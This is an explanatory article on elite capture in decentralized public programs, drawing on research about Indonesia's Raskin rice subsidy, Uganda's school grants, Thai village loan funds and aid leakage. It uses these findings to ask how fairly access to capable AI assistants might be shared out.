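# Elite capture and access to capable AI assistants: what research on decentralization predicts

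## What is elite capture, and why does decentralization raise the question?

Elite capture occurs when well-placed people take more of a shared benefit than its rules or purpose entitle them to. The term comes up most often in the study of public programs in poorer countries, where a central government pays for food, credit, school grants or jobs and people at the local level decide who gets them. The elites in these programs are usually people who hold office or have unusual wealth or standing in the local community, such as landowners, chiefs and elected officials.

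Indonesia's subsidized rice program, Raskin ("rice for the poor"), is a useful example of how a benefit can fail to reach the people it is meant for, because researchers have traced the rice most of the way from the central government to households. The program began in 1998. By 2012 it had a budget of more than US$1.5 billion and aimed to serve 17.5 million poor households. Each could buy 15 kilograms of rice a month, about half of what a typical household eats, at roughly a fifth of the market price. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment*, studied the program in more than 550 villages. Where it ran as usual, eligible households received only about a third of the intended subsidy.

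Some of the problems start in the capital, where the government sets the budget and draws up the list of households. *The Effectiveness of the Raskin Program* (Hastuti, Mawardi and colleagues, 2008), an evaluation by Indonesia's SMERU Research Institute, reports that planners wanted to reach 19.1 million poor households in 2007 but the government agreed to pay for 15.8 million, which left 3.3 million with no quota. The State Logistics Agency, Bulog, then carries the rice to distribution points around the country, and Hastuti and colleagues found that it did this fairly well. Most of the problems arose between the distribution point and the household.

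The village handles that last stretch. The village head usually appoints one villager to fetch the rice once a month, collect the households' payments, hand out the rice and send the money back up. In the average village that Banerjee and colleagues studied, the job covered about five tons a month for 336 eligible households, with little supervision from the center.

Each of these tasks gives someone a chance to divert part of the benefit. Some rice can be lost before it reaches any household. The economist Benjamin Olken compared official records of the rice sent to each region with the amounts that households there reported receiving, and concluded in the NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Corruption* that at least 18 percent had apparently disappeared. Distributors can also sell rice to households that are not on the list. In the villages where Banerjee and colleagues did not change the program,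 63 percent of ineligible households had bought some in the previous two months. Distributors can also charge too much. Eligible households paid 42 percent more than the official price, and although part of the markup covered transport and storage that the central government did not pay for, it often seems to have exceeded those costs. The money collected must also be sent back, and Hastuti and colleagues found villages and whole subdistricts that went without rice for a time, in some cases because payments were overdue.

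Households lost more of the subsidy to missing kilograms than to overcharging. The official price was only about a fifth of the market price, so a 42 percent markup on it cost a household about a tenth of the subsidy on each kilogram. A household that received a third of its subsidy at the inflated price was taking home five or six kilograms a month instead of 15. Most households could not have worked this out for themselves, because only 30 percent of those on the list knew they were on it.

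Elite capture accounts for less of this than the totals suggest. In the parts of East Java that Hastuti and colleagues visited, villages agreed at meetings to divide the rice evenly among all households, rich and poor. That broke the program's rules and left poor households with 4 to 7 kilograms instead of the 10 they were due at the time, but a landlord who receives the same share as everyone else has hardly captured the program. Banerjee and colleagues add that the official list contains mistakes, and that a public-spirited village head may deliberately depart from it to feed poor families it missed. A gap between what poor households are due and what they receive is therefore a reason to look for capture, but it does not show who gained or why.

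### Capture, corruption and clientelism

In *Decentralised targeting of transfer programmes*, the economist Dilip Mookherjee (2023) separates the possible reasons by asking who trades what with whom. He begins with two groups at the top of a village or town. Traditional elites are landlords, influential families, religious or tribal leaders and wealthy business people, with long-standing ties to poorer households. Political elites are local government officials, who are elected by voters or appointed by higher authorities and hold office only for a time.

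In Mookherjee's strict sense, elite capture is a bargain between these traditional and political elites, in which officials steer government benefits or other privileges to the traditional elite in return for campaign money or bribes. Corruption is when officials keep benefits for private gain, or favor households that pay bribes or have personal connections. Political clientelism is an exchange with ordinary people, in which officials give benefits to supporters in return for votes.

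The three terms describe different ways a village head can misuse the village's monthly rice. A head who sells ten sacks at the market and pockets the money is corrupt. One who sends extra sacks to the landowner who paid for the last campaign takes part in elite capture. One who gives full rations to poor families that voted as the head wanted, and nothing to equally poor families that did not, practices clientelism.

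Mookherjee nevertheless calls both capture and corruption "elite capture", because the two are often hard to separate in practice. The landowner may be the village head, or the village head's cousin. When the same person or family holds both the land and the office, the landowner doesn't need to bargain with the official, and capture becomes self-dealing. Capture and corruption also both move benefits from ordinary households to people with more wealth or power.

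Clientelism is distinct from elite capture because different people benefit. Capture hurts everyone outside the elite, while clientelism helps some ordinary people at the expense of others who are just as deserving. Clientelism may even tilt a program toward the poor, since a bag of rice means more to a poor family and its vote therefore costs less to buy. Supporters may still lose in the long run if officials who can buy votes stop worrying about whether the clinic is open. Closer elections tend to restrain capture, but they also give insecure incumbents more reason to buy votes, so treating the two as one problem could easily lead to a remedy for capture that makes clientelism worse.

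### Measuring who gets what

Economists use "targeting" to mean directing benefits to the people they are intended for. Targeting can fail through inclusion errors, in which other people receive the benefit, or exclusion errors, in which intended recipients do not.

Raskin produced plenty of both errors, and one fell while the other rose. Between 2005 and 2006, according to Hastuti and colleagues, the share of poor households that received the rice rose from 62.9 to 82.7 percent, so the exclusion error dropped from about 37 percent to about 17. But the share of nonpoor households that received it also rose, from 23.8 to 31.8 percent. When a program spreads a fixed amount of rice more widely, fewer poor families miss out entirely, more families who don't need it get some, and the portions shrink.

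Elite capture tends to appear as inclusion error, because benefits go to people who aren't entitled to them. Clientelism is harder to spot. If a program can fund only half of the eligible families, an official can pick the loyal half, and every family on the list will qualify. The wrong lies in which eligible families are left out, and Mookherjee notes that auditors and outside researchers often struggle to prove it.

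Discretion, an official's freedom to choose who receives a benefit, makes all of this possible. One way to reduce it is a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from facts that are easy to check. Governments use such formulas where few people have payslips or tax records. Officials first survey a sample of households, recording what each one consumes and facts an interviewer can see or confirm, such as its assets, its size and its members' schooling. Statisticians then weight each fact by how well it predicts consumption. Next, a census collects the same facts for everybody, the formula turns them into a score, and households that score below a cutoff qualify.

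A formula of this kind doesn't favor anyone's relatives, but it also omits whatever the survey left out. Mookherjee gives the examples of land quality, which neighbors know about and questionnaires miss, and of sudden misfortunes such as an illness or a failed crop, which can make a family poor long before the next census. A formula also doesn't remove discretion if a person still hands out the goods. Raskin's list came from a proxy means test that the government updated every three years, and village officials departed from the list every month.

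Before those officials divided the rice within a community, someone higher up had divided it between communities, and that decision can go wrong independently. Typically, the central or provincial government gives each district a budget, district officials share it out among villages, and village officials choose households. District officials may favor their home area, their ethnic group or the places where extra money will win their party the most votes. Mookherjee cites work by the economist Lisa Tarquinio on drought relief in three South Indian states, where the electoral interests of state politicians influenced which areas got help. One in three areas that suffered drought received no relief, and a third of the relief declarations went to areas that had no drought, errors that even an honest village council could not have corrected.

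### Why governments moved delivery closer to the village

For about four decades after 1950, developing countries mostly ran their programs centrally. Civil servants who answered to a national or state government allocated land, irrigation water, fertilizer, credit, food aid and much else. According to Mookherjee, this arrangement lost support because so much went missing or reached the wrong people, and because distant offices responded slowly to local needs.

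Decentralization was the remedy that spread after about 1990. It moves decisions about a program from central officials to local governments or communities. The word has covered many different arrangements, and *Understanding decentralisation* (Faguet, 2023), a review of five decades of research, links this to the mixed results that long troubled the field. In many countries, authority passed from state bureaucrats to elected local officials. Some programs went further and had community groups design and run projects, an approach the World Bank has sponsored in nearly 90 countries.

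Supporters of decentralization argued that local officials know things a ministry does not, such as which widow has no sons to support her or which canal silts up first. They also argued that local officials are easier to hold accountable because they live among the people they serve, who can complain to them on the street and vote them out. The World Bank built its 2004 World Development Report around accountability, arguing that services would improve if poor people could monitor and discipline those who provide them.

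The case for decentralization requires local officials who both know which families are poor and have a reason to help them. An official who has the knowledge but no reason to help can use it to work out which families are safe to ignore. Raskin gives some reason for caution about relying on elections to prevent this. About 70 percent of the villages that Banerjee and colleagues studied had elected heads, and the elections were competitive, yet eligible households across the sample were losing most of their subsidy. People can't easily punish an official for withholding a subsidy when they don't know how much they are owed.

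The objection to local control is much older than the policy of decentralization. In *The Federalist 10*, published in a New York newspaper in November 1787, James Madison supported a strong American union and warned that small political units are the easiest to dominate. He reasoned that a small society contains few distinct interests, so a single interest will often command a majority. The fewer people in that majority and the closer together they live, "the more easily will they concert and execute their plans of oppression". A large republic, he argued, contains more interests, and people who share a bad purpose have more trouble finding and trusting one another.

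Bardhan and Mookherjee, in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), trace to Madison's Federalist No. 10 the common presumption that vested interests capture lower levels of government more easily. The link is real but imperfect, because Madison feared majorities. He expected a minority faction to lose the vote, and the "wicked" projects he listed include the abolition of debts and an equal division of property, which a landed elite would be unlikely to favor. Later writers kept his point about how easily small groups organize but applied it to a rich minority, the group he trusted elections to stop. Madison also conceded that a representative with too many constituents will know too little about their local circumstances, which is an early version of the information argument for decentralization.

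In India the worry about local elites was more direct. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of the country's constitution and came from a caste that villages treated as untouchable, presented the draft to the Constituent Assembly in 1948. Some members complained that it gave villages and their councils no real place. According to the Centre for Law and Policy Research (CLPR), Ambedkar replied by calling the village "a sink of localism, a den of ignorance, narrow-mindedness and communalism" and welcomed the draft's choice of the individual as its basic unit. In Indian usage, communalism means hostility between religious or social groups. Several members were offended, and one answered that the country had learned its love of the village republic from Gandhi.

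Neither Madison nor Ambedkar had measurements, and in the theory that Bardhan and Mookherjee later built, the answer depends on local conditions. Since then, some governments have begun to move decisions back to the center, often through databases and fixed formulas. Mookherjee calls this recentralization.

### AI assistants and AI agents

People have recently begun to ask how access to capable AI systems will be distributed. An AI assistant helps a user, for instance by answering questions, drafting a letter or explaining a contract. An AI agent also carries out tasks on the user's behalf, such as writing and testing software or searching through records, and one person can run several agents at once. Some of these systems are much more capable than others, and the companies that build them decide, within any limits governments set, whom to serve, what to charge and how much each customer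 may use. Someone with better agents, or more of them, may be able to do things that other people can't, so it matters who gets the best ones and whether well-placed people could take more than their share.

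## When does theory predict that local control will increase capture?

Madison argued that capture is more likely in small places because a small group can organize more easily. Bardhan and Mookherjee asked whether this argument still holds after accounting for voters, parties and campaign money. Older theories of federalism had mostly considered other issues, such as whether one district's decisions affect its neighbors and whether people in different places want different services. Mookherjee (2014), in *Political Decentralization*, distinguishes these first-generation theories from a second generation about capture and whether local governments answer to their citizens.

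### How campaign money buys extra weight

Bardhan and Mookherjee circulated a long version of their model in 1999 as *Relative Capture of Local and Central Governments* and condensed it into their 2000 article. In the model, two parties compete for office in a district of poor, middle-income and rich voters. Each announces a policy before the election and carries it out if it wins.

Informed voters know what each policy would do for them and lean toward the party that would leave them better off. The rest lean toward whichever party spends more on its campaign. All voters also have loyalties unrelated to policy or money. The rich are at least as likely to be informed as the middle class, and the poor are the least likely.

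Only the rich have a lobby. Some of them pay into it and the others let their neighbors pay. The lobby offers each party campaign money that depends on the policy the party announces, so a party that moves toward what the rich want loses some informed votes but can use the money to win uninformed ones. Bardhan and Mookherjee show that each party ends up choosing the policy that maximizes

V = βₚαₚUₚ(π) + βₘαₘUₘ(π) + βᵣ{αᵣ + ℓχG}Uᵣ(π)

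Here π is the policy, and U is the welfare it gives a member of each class, which can be poor (p), middle-income (m) or rich (r). β is a class's share of the population, and α is the share of that class that is informed. ℓ is the share of the rich who contribute to the lobby, and G is the party's probability of winning. χ measures how effectively campaign money wins votes. It equals the share of all voters who are uninformed multiplied by h, which measures how strongly spending sways them.

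Leaving out β, the coefficient on each U is the weight that one person of that class carries in the party's decision. A poor person's weight is αₚ, and a rich person's is αᵣ + ℓχG, where ℓχG is the part the lobby buys. G appears because a party's promise is worth something to the lobby only if the party wins, so likely winners get more money. If everybody were informed, every α would be 1, χ would be 0, and the parties would maximize average welfare.

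Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of voters are poor, 30 percent are middle-income and 10 percent are rich, and that 40 percent of the poor, 60 percent of the middle-income and 80 percent of the rich are informed. Half of all voters are then uninformed. Let h be 2, so that χ is 1, and suppose that 80 percent of the rich contribute and the election is a toss-up. A rich person's weight is then 0.8 + (0.8 × 1 × 0.5) = 1.2, three times a poor person's 0.4.

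Abolishing the lobby would only bring that ratio down to two, because the rich would still be twice as likely to know what they were voting for. Informing half of poor voters instead of 40 percent would lower the ratio to about 2.3, mostly because each poor person would count for more, and partly because there would be fewer uninformed voters for campaign money to sway.

Inequality raises capture through the same channel. Bardhan and Mookherjee assume that moving from poverty to a middle income increases a person's political awareness more than moving from a middle income to wealth. A district with many rich and poor people and few in the middle therefore has more uninformed voters, and campaign money sways more votes there.

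### Local and national elections compared

Local and national elections would produce exactly the same policies if every district had the same mix of classes and swung the same way at every election, voters knew as much about local politics as about national politics, the rich were equally well organized at both levels, and the party with a majority governed alone. Decentralization would then have no effect on capture, so any effect it does have must come from at least one of these conditions failing.

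Either of two differences between local and national politics makes local governments easier to capture, as Madison argued. First, national politics gets more media attention, so voters may know less about what their own council is doing. Second, the rich of a whole country are more numerous and varied than the rich of one district and have more trouble coordinating, so a smaller share of them may contribute to lobbying.

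Electoral competition can make local governments either more or less captured than the national government. In a party stronghold, the lobby can predict the winner and directs its money to that party. With the numbers above, a party with a 90 percent chance of winning would give a rich person a weight of 1.52, nearly four times a poor person's. If one party dominates half the districts and its rival dominates the other half, the national election is close but every local election is lopsided, so the local governments are more captured.

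But suppose all districts lean slightly toward the same party, and each has its own upsets. These largely cancel out across the country, so that party is more certain of winning nationally than in any one district. The lobby then has more reason to invest in national politics, and local governments are captured less than the national one.

In a national campaign, a party can also spend the lobby's contributions wherever they win the most votes. In this model, that means the most unequal districts, where the most voters are uninformed. In the simplest version, the parties spend everything there, and the national government is as captured as the most captured local government. If each extra dollar wins fewer votes than the one before, which Bardhan and Mookherjee think is more realistic, the parties spread their spending, and national capture is between the levels in the least and most captured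 districts. Decentralization then raises capture in unequal districts and lowers it in equal ones.

National and local governments also differ in how they share power. When two parties govern nationally in coalition, policy is a compromise between their platforms, weighted by their strength in the legislature. For programs such as tax-funded welfare, Bardhan and Mookherjee find that this compromise favors the rich less than the policy of most local governments, where the dominant party governs alone.

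### An illustration with two districts

The following example is an illustration, with invented numbers. A village has 10 elite households and 90 others, and each household's share of a program's budget is proportional to its political weight. (A politician who maximized a weighted sum like the one above would divide the budget this way if doubling a household's benefit always added the same amount to its welfare.) With a budget of 100 units, the division looks like this:

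| Weight of an elite household (others = 1) | Elite share of the budget | Units per elite household | Units per other household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 25% | 2.50 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 40% | 4.00 | 0.67 |

Suppose one such village is in an equal district and another is in an unequal one. The center applies a weight of 3 in both, perhaps because it must treat all districts alike. Local control would produce a weight of 1 in the equal district and 6 in the unequal one. Decentralizing therefore raises ordinary households' share of the budget from 75 to 90 percent in the equal district and cuts it from 75 to 60 percent in the unequal one.

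The gain and the loss happen to be equal, so a study that combined the two villages would find that elites took 25 percent both before and after decentralization. It might conclude that decentralization made no difference, even though it moved a fifth of ordinary households' benefits in each village.

This is roughly why Bardhan and Mookherjee say that theory can't settle the matter. Theory predicts the direction of each effect, but the effects work against each other. Finding out which is larger in a given country requires measuring how much voters there know about each level of government, how lopsided the elections are and how much inequality varies between districts. Field studies are also needed to test whether unequal places really do have more capture.

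### Bribes at the center, capture in the village

The comparison so far is between two elected governments that choose policies. A central government also needs people to deliver what it promises, and it may not be able to supervise them.

Bardhan and Mookherjee (2005), in *Decentralizing antipoverty program delivery in developing countries*, add corrupt, hard-to-monitor central bureaucrats to a model in which elites can capture either level of government. Local delivery is more cost-effective, and as long as the program is small, it also does better at reaching the poor within a region. It may do worse at distributing funds between regions, because local elites have the most control in the poorest regions, and a center that relies on local governments there ends up sending them smaller grants. Poor households in those regions can then lose both from the smaller grant and from the elite taking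 a larger share of it.

Bardhan and Mookherjee's *Decentralisation and Accountability in Infrastructure Delivery in Developing Countries* (2006) covers services that people would pay for, such as irrigation or electricity. An earlier version, *Corruption and Decentralization of Infrastructure Delivery in Developing Countries* (2001), works through the steps of the argument.

In the case of irrigation water, the central official who controls it behaves like a monopolist and sells it for bribes. Large farmers value the water more than small farmers do and would pay more, but the official is an outsider on a temporary posting and can't tell them apart. A large farmer can pose as several small ones by splitting the land among relatives. To discourage this, the official makes the small farmers' deal unattractive by giving them less water. Everybody gets too little water, especially small farmers,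 who pay bribes equal to the full value of what they get.

If an elected local government takes over the job, the bribes stop, but the government gives large farmers' welfare δ times as much weight as small farmers'. The result depends on who pays for the water.

If the money comes from local taxes, large farmers use their influence to escape the tax, and small farmers pay for everyone. Large farmers then receive water until the last unit is worth only 1/δ of its cost. If δ is 3, small farmers pay three dollars for the last dollar's worth of water a large farmer receives. This arrangement works better than control by the bribe-taking official if δ is close to 1, and worse if δ is large enough.

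User fees protect small farmers better, because a farmer who thinks the fee is too high can refuse to buy. In the model, local delivery paid for by fees leaves nobody worse off than the central system did, no matter how far the elite has captured the local government. Bardhan and Mookherjee call this their most important result. But a captured local government sets the small farmers' fee at what the water is worth to them, so they are no better off than when they paid bribes, and the large farmers get all the gains. Fees also don't work for programs whose recipients are too poor to pay.

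Grants from the central government cause different problems. The local government can spend less of the money on water and more on other things the elite wants, so small farmers get too little water. Every district also has a reason to exaggerate its needs. The central government can't check these claims, so it pays a fixed sum, which is too small when need is greatest.

The water model also shows why corruption statistics need careful interpretation. Replacing bribe-taking officials with a captured council reduces bribery and increases the total supply of water, even if small farmers end up worse off. Bardhan and Mookherjee cite Fisman and Gatti's study of 57 countries, which found less corruption where local governments did more of the public spending. But lower corruption is weak evidence of who received the services. *How Important Is Capture?*, a chapter on participatory programs and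 local decentralization, opens by questioning whether corruption in the narrow sense is the real worry, or whether routine and legal ways of extracting benefits matter more.

### A leader who fears only the loss of funds

Many aid projects bypass elected councils and work through a village association and its leader. In *Monitoring Elite Capture in Community-Driven Development*, Platteau (2004) bases his account of such projects on a case from the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. A European aid organization spent two years strengthening an association founded by a young schoolteacher, the son of a local chief, before releasing any money for investment. The organization later discovered that he had falsified accounts and inflated invoices. When it asked for sanctions, the members re-elected him, and the accountant who had helped expose him lost his job. The members said he had taken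 more than the others, but "it is understandable because he is the leader".

Platteau doesn't think the members were fooled. The donor would pay only a group that endorsed its leader, and only the leader knew how to deal with donors. The members would get nothing if they refused his offer, so he could propose almost any division of the money that left them something. Economists call this an ultimatum game, and the standard prediction is that the person who makes the offer keeps nearly everything.

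*The Risk of Resource Misappropriation in Community-Driven Development* (Platteau and Gaspart, 2003) shows that a donor can't prevent theft by a local leader just by paying in installments and stopping if the leader steals. Once the last installment arrives, the leader has no future payments to lose and will steal it. A donor who foresees this won't pay the last installment, but then the leader will steal the one before it for the same reason, and so on back to the first.

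They avoid this problem by assuming that villagers hold a norm of fairness over time and won't let the leader cut their share from one round to the next. In a project with two installments, the leader offers villagers a tolerable share of the first because he fears losing the second, and under the norm he must then offer them the same share of the second.

Even so, he keeps much of the aid. Platteau and Gaspart simulated the model under various assumptions. In one case, the donor is poor at detecting fraud, values help in the second period at only 40 percent of help now, and could redirect only 40 percent of any money it withheld. The villagers then receive about a third of the aid. When detection is eight times as effective and both of the other figures are 80 percent, they receive three-quarters, the largest share in any case Platteau and Gaspart report.

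A donor in a hurry does particularly badly, because the more it pays up front, the less it can withhold later. Competition between donors also weakens the threat to withhold money, since a leader dropped by one donor can turn to another. Donors could share the names of leaders who steal, but Platteau points out that the taxpayers and members of the public who fund donors tend to see a detected theft as evidence that the project failed. A donor that reports theft honestly may therefore lose support to one that keeps quiet.

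The weakest part of the theory is its assumption that villagers are too weak to bargain over their share but strong enough to make the leader keep his promise about it. The installments would not protect villagers who couldn't enforce that promise, and might be unnecessary if villagers could bargain. Villagers also have little reason to report a theft, because both they and the leader would lose the next payment. Arnall, Thomas and colleagues (2013), who examined two aid projects in rural Mozambique, give more attention to how ordinary members monitor and control their leaders, and find that local elites contribute in different ways in different places. Platteau accepts that some leaders are honest and some villagers can resist, but says he assumes the worst in order to design safeguards.

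### When the center is no better

The election model also makes doubtful assumptions. It assumes that elites gain influence only by funding campaigns, but a landlord who controls a village's jobs and credit may not need to. It assumes that voters respond only to policies and advertising, so it leaves out the clientelism that close elections can encourage, such as giving voters a bag of rice for their vote.

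The assumption that the center treats all districts alike is also doubtful. Mookherjee cites research on road building in Kenya, where presidents strongly favored their own ethnic groups in periods of autocracy but not under democracy. A captured or partisan center can choose which districts to give less to, and the uniform weight of 3 in the village example doesn't account for this.

The case for central control also weakens if elites have more influence at the center than the example assumed. If the center's weight were 6, local control would help ordinary households in the equal district and change nothing in the unequal one, where the elite would still take 40 percent. Ordinary households could therefore only gain from decentralization, whereas they could only lose if the center's weight were 1. Proof that local elites take too much is thus not enough to justify moving decisions to the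 center, or putting companies or governments in charge of who gets AI.

Platteau's leader is a harder case, because only the funder's threat to cut him off restrains him. A national government should be able to make that threat more effectively than an aid organization. It expects to keep paying local governments indefinitely, so there is no last installment to steal, and if it is the only funder, a local government that it cuts off has no other funder to turn to. But it has to be able and willing to carry out the threat. Ceará, in northeastern Brazil, is one of two places with large-scale decentralization that Platteau and Gaspart contrast. The state government there handed services to the municipalities but kept tight control of the parts that mayors and landowners could have used for patronage, and told rural people what they were entitled to expect.

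The Indian state of Kerala looked at least as promising. Its poor were literate and well organized after decades of political struggle, and from 1996 its left-wing government gave local bodies 35 to 40 percent of the budget for new development plans. But political parties ran the local councils as well as the state. A party that dominated a council tended to reward its own sympathizers, and the state's leaders had little reason to stop this, since it helped their party. Attendance at village assemblies was extraordinary at first but soon fell. The Communist Party, which had launched the program, refused to renominate many of the local officials who had worked hardest for it, and was the main loser in the next local elections.

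## How much do local elites take, and where do they take most?

In theory, local control can raise or lower capture, so researchers have had to measure what elites take. Their estimates range from most of a school grant in Uganda to an advantage in Indonesia that barely changed what poor people gained. The estimates differ partly because researchers measured different things. Some counted money that never arrived, others compared people who got a benefit with those who didn't, and a few looked only at how villages fare under stronger or weaker elites.

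### Three cases of substantial capture

In the early 1990s, Uganda's government owed every state primary school a grant for non-wage costs such as textbooks and chalk. The grant was 2,500 shillings a year for each child in the first four grades and 4,000 for each child in the next three. The central government sent the money to district offices, which had to pass it on to the schools.

Reinikka and Svensson (2004), in *Local Capture*, measured how much of the central government's money reached schools. In 1996 they surveyed 250 schools and compared what the schools' own books showed them receiving from 1991 to 1995 with what the government had paid out. Schools had received 13 percent of the money on average, and most had received nothing. The share rose toward the end of the period, but was still only 22 percent in 1995.

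Treasury cheques and the districts' own records confirm that the money reached the districts, where it went missing. The schools had little reason to understate what they received, because they kept their books for themselves and parents, who paid more than 60 percent of the schools' costs and wanted to see the accounts.

It is less certain who gained. Reinikka and Svensson found no sign that districts had used the grant to increase spending on other services. After they published their results, newspapers reported indictments of district education officers, but the accounts that the survey team gathered point mostly to politics. Districts used the money to raise councillors' allowances, and well-connected citizens and local politicians met with district officials on the day it arrived to decide what to do with it. According to earlier research on Ugandan politics, such money could pay for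 campaigns for friends and relatives and gifts of salt, sugar and beer to unhappy voters. This is a mixture of corruption, elite capture and clientelism, which the survey can't separate.

Schools in richer communities lost less of their grants, which Reinikka and Svensson explain as the result of bargaining. In their model, a district official offers a school part of its grant. Parents can accept, or spend time and money finding out what the center released and then protest. If the protest succeeds, the school gets the whole grant and the official pays a fine. The official therefore offers just enough to make a protest not worth the trouble, and offers nothing to a community too poor to investigate. The data fit this model, since a 1 percent rise in a community's income raised the average school's share of its grant by 0.3 percentage points. A World Bank analysis based on budget figures had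 missed this difference and concluded that the poorest and richest fifths of households benefited about equally from spending on primary schools.

Officials could take the grant money more easily because most parents and teachers didn't know the grant existed. Teachers did know their own salaries, so failing to pay them would have provoked much more protest. The government later began publishing the grant transfers in newspapers, as Reinikka and Svensson (2004) describe in a companion article.

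Similar surveys found that 57 percent of nonwage school funds in Tanzania and 49 percent in Ghana never reached the schools, which suggests that Uganda's losses weren't exceptional, even though it had just come through two decades of conflict. Both figures are rough because the Tanzanian survey covered only 45 schools and the Ghanaian one relied on people's memories. The Zambian survey is more informative because it followed two kinds of grant. Schools mostly received the grants that a rule fixed for each school, but only about a quarter of the money that district officials could allocate at their discretion reached them. School staff also understood the fixed grant well, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the rule and how much from people knowing about it.

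In Thailand, money from a government lending program did reach villagers, but it often went to the wrong ones. In 2001 and 2002 the government gave one million baht (about US$22,500) each to more than 90 percent of the country's rural villages. An elected committee in each village decided who could borrow and on what terms. Vera Cossio (2018), in *Essays on Development Economics*, used household surveys that had begun before the program to see whom the committees chose. The study defined the elite as village council members and counted a household as connected if it included a member, was close kin to one, or already had social or economic ties with one.

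Connected households were 20 percentage points more likely to get a loan. Some of this gap may be innocent, because a committee knows more about the people its members deal with. When Vera Cossio accounted for each household's credit history, type of business, family characteristics and number of ties in the village, the gap fell to 10 points.

The interest rates are better evidence of favoritism. Vera Cossio found 344 households that had borrowed from both the village fund and nearby privately financed credit groups. Connected households paid an initial rate about 1.5 percentage points lower on the fund's loans than on the private ones, and the fund earned 2 points less on them. Unconnected households got much the same terms from both. Since this compares the same household's loans from two lenders, the connected households can't have got the discount just by being safer borrowers.

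Loans are easier to misdirect than food aid. Neighbors can see who is hungry, but only people who trade or work with a family are likely to know whether it would use a loan well, and nobody outside the village can check. The Thai committees did badly whether the goal was to help the poor or to fund the most productive households. Their borrowers were richer and less productive than the villagers who didn't borrow, and 60 percent of the most productive quarter of households got no loan.

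Informal lending made up for about a third of the gap. Connected households lent money on, and unconnected households increased their informal borrowing by 30 percent, mostly from relatives. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From Empowerment to Inequality* (2024), an account of the research, puts the average interest on these informal loans at 14 percent a year, twice the fund's own rate. *Targeting Credit through Community Members* (Vera-Cossio 2022), the published version of the study, estimates that ending the connected households' advantage would cut inequality within villages by 9.7 percent and raise their output by 0.9 to 1.5 percent, so the favoritism increased inequality much more than it reduced output.

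National elites can capture funds too. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) compares the aid that the 22 countries most dependent on World Bank aid received each quarter from 1990 to 2010 with the bank deposits their residents held abroad. When a country received aid worth 1 percent of its GDP, its residents' deposits in secretive financial centers such as Switzerland and Luxembourg rose by 3.4 percent in the same quarter. Their deposits in places like Germany and France didn't rise. The secret deposits averaged 2.2 percent of GDP, so the increase was about 0.075 percent of GDP, or 7.5 percent of the aid.

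The estimate depends on which countries are in the sample. In the seven countries most dependent on aid, about 15 percent of it leaked. In a wider group of 46, the figure was about 4 percent, which Andersen and colleagues can't distinguish statistically from zero.

They also can't see who owns the accounts. The owners are almost certainly rich, since poor people in these countries often have no bank account, but they could be local contractors whom the aid project paid for honest work. If so, deposits should have risen most where local contractors did most of the work, but they rose less there. The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out money spent on houses and luxury goods, and it misses Swiss accounts held through Panamanian companies. It is a rough measure of one kind of loss, in countries that receive about a tenth of all World Bank payments. Still, it gives little reason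 to expect that leaving a program with the national government would prevent capture.

### Why capture cost so little in Indonesia

Heavy capture seemed likely in Indonesia too, given its reputation for corruption and the rice that went missing from Raskin. In *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) asked residents of 400 villages in three provinces to name their neighborhood's leaders and the leaders' relatives. They counted a household as elite if at least two people named it, and they distinguished formal leaders, such as village heads and their staff, from informal ones, such as teachers and religious leaders. They then compared elite and ordinary households at the same level of consumption, so that a village head's cousin who got aid because she was poor wouldn't look like a case of capture.

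The programs were Raskin, free health insurance for the poor, a temporary cash payment of about US$10 a month, and PKH, a longer-term cash program for very poor families with children. The table gives results from *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the study. The two middle columns show how much more likely, in percentage points, leaders and their relatives were to receive a benefit than equally well-off neighbors. The last two columns compare possible improvements on a scale where 0 is no program and 100 is a program that reaches exactly the poorest households.

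| Program | Share of households receiving it | Formal leaders' advantage | Informal leaders' advantage | Gain from ending formal leaders' advantage | Gain from a well-run proxy means test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 42% | +8.2 | −6.4 | 1.2 | 17 |
| Temporary cash aid (2008) | 39% | +4.7 | −6.6 | 0.8 | 17 |
| Raskin rice | 75% | +3.2 | −6.1 | 0.4 | 7 |
| PKH | 12% | −3.4 to −4.2 | −2.0 to −3.3 | −0.2 | 15 |

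Formal leaders favored themselves and their families in three of the four programs. Informal leaders got less than their neighbors in all four, perhaps because their influence depends on their reputation. But even in the health insurance program, where the formal leaders' advantage was largest, ending it would have added only about one point out of 100.

To see why, imagine a village of 1,000 households in which 420 have an insurance card. Formal leaders and their relatives make up at most 15 percent of the village, or 150 households. Each is 8 points likelier to have a card than it should be, so 12 cards are in the wrong hands, which is just under 3 percent of the total. And those hands belong to families that are only about 9 percent better off than everyone else. Multiplying the three parts together gives

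0.15 × (0.08 ÷ 0.42) × 0.09 ≈ 0.003

so capture makes the average cardholder about three-tenths of one percent richer than the average cardholder would otherwise be.

Alatas and colleagues also estimate the welfare loss, assuming that the value of a little extra money falls with the cube of a household's consumption. On that assumption, the same benefit is worth about 23 percent less to a household that is 9 percent better off. If 3 percent of a program's cards lose 23 percent of their value, the program loses about 0.7 percent of its total value. The full simulation, which uses data on each household, gives a similar result, with an end to capture by formal leaders adding about half a point on the 100-point scale, averaged over the four programs. Running the proxy means test properly would add more than 20 times as much. In PKH, where Alatas and colleagues could trace the source of that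 gain, most of it came from more accurate data on the households that officials already interviewed.

PKH was also an experiment. Families could get US$67 to US$250 a year for six years, which gave leaders good reason to cheat. In half of the 400 villages, the government chose families with its usual formula. In the rest, a neighborhood meeting ranked households from poorest to richest, and in half of those villages the neighborhood head invited only five to eight leaders. Even in those small meetings, the leaders didn't favor themselves or their relatives. They also picked families similar to those picked by open meetings, so there is no sign that they rewarded their friends instead.

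One explanation is that PKH was for the very poorest, and a village head's brother is harder to pass off as destitute than as middle-income. PKH also left officials less room to add names later, which may have mattered.

This second explanation fits what Alatas and colleagues found when they compared official lists with actual recipients. They saw no capture in the government's 2008 list of poor households, wherever they set the poverty line. The formal leaders' advantage appeared only in who received the cash, the card or the rice, so it must have come from changes officials made while handing out the benefits. Such capture can happen even when the list is perfect. Alatas and colleagues cite a similar result from nine Ethiopian villages, where political connections didn't help people get into a food-for-work program but did get them more food or cash for each day they worked.

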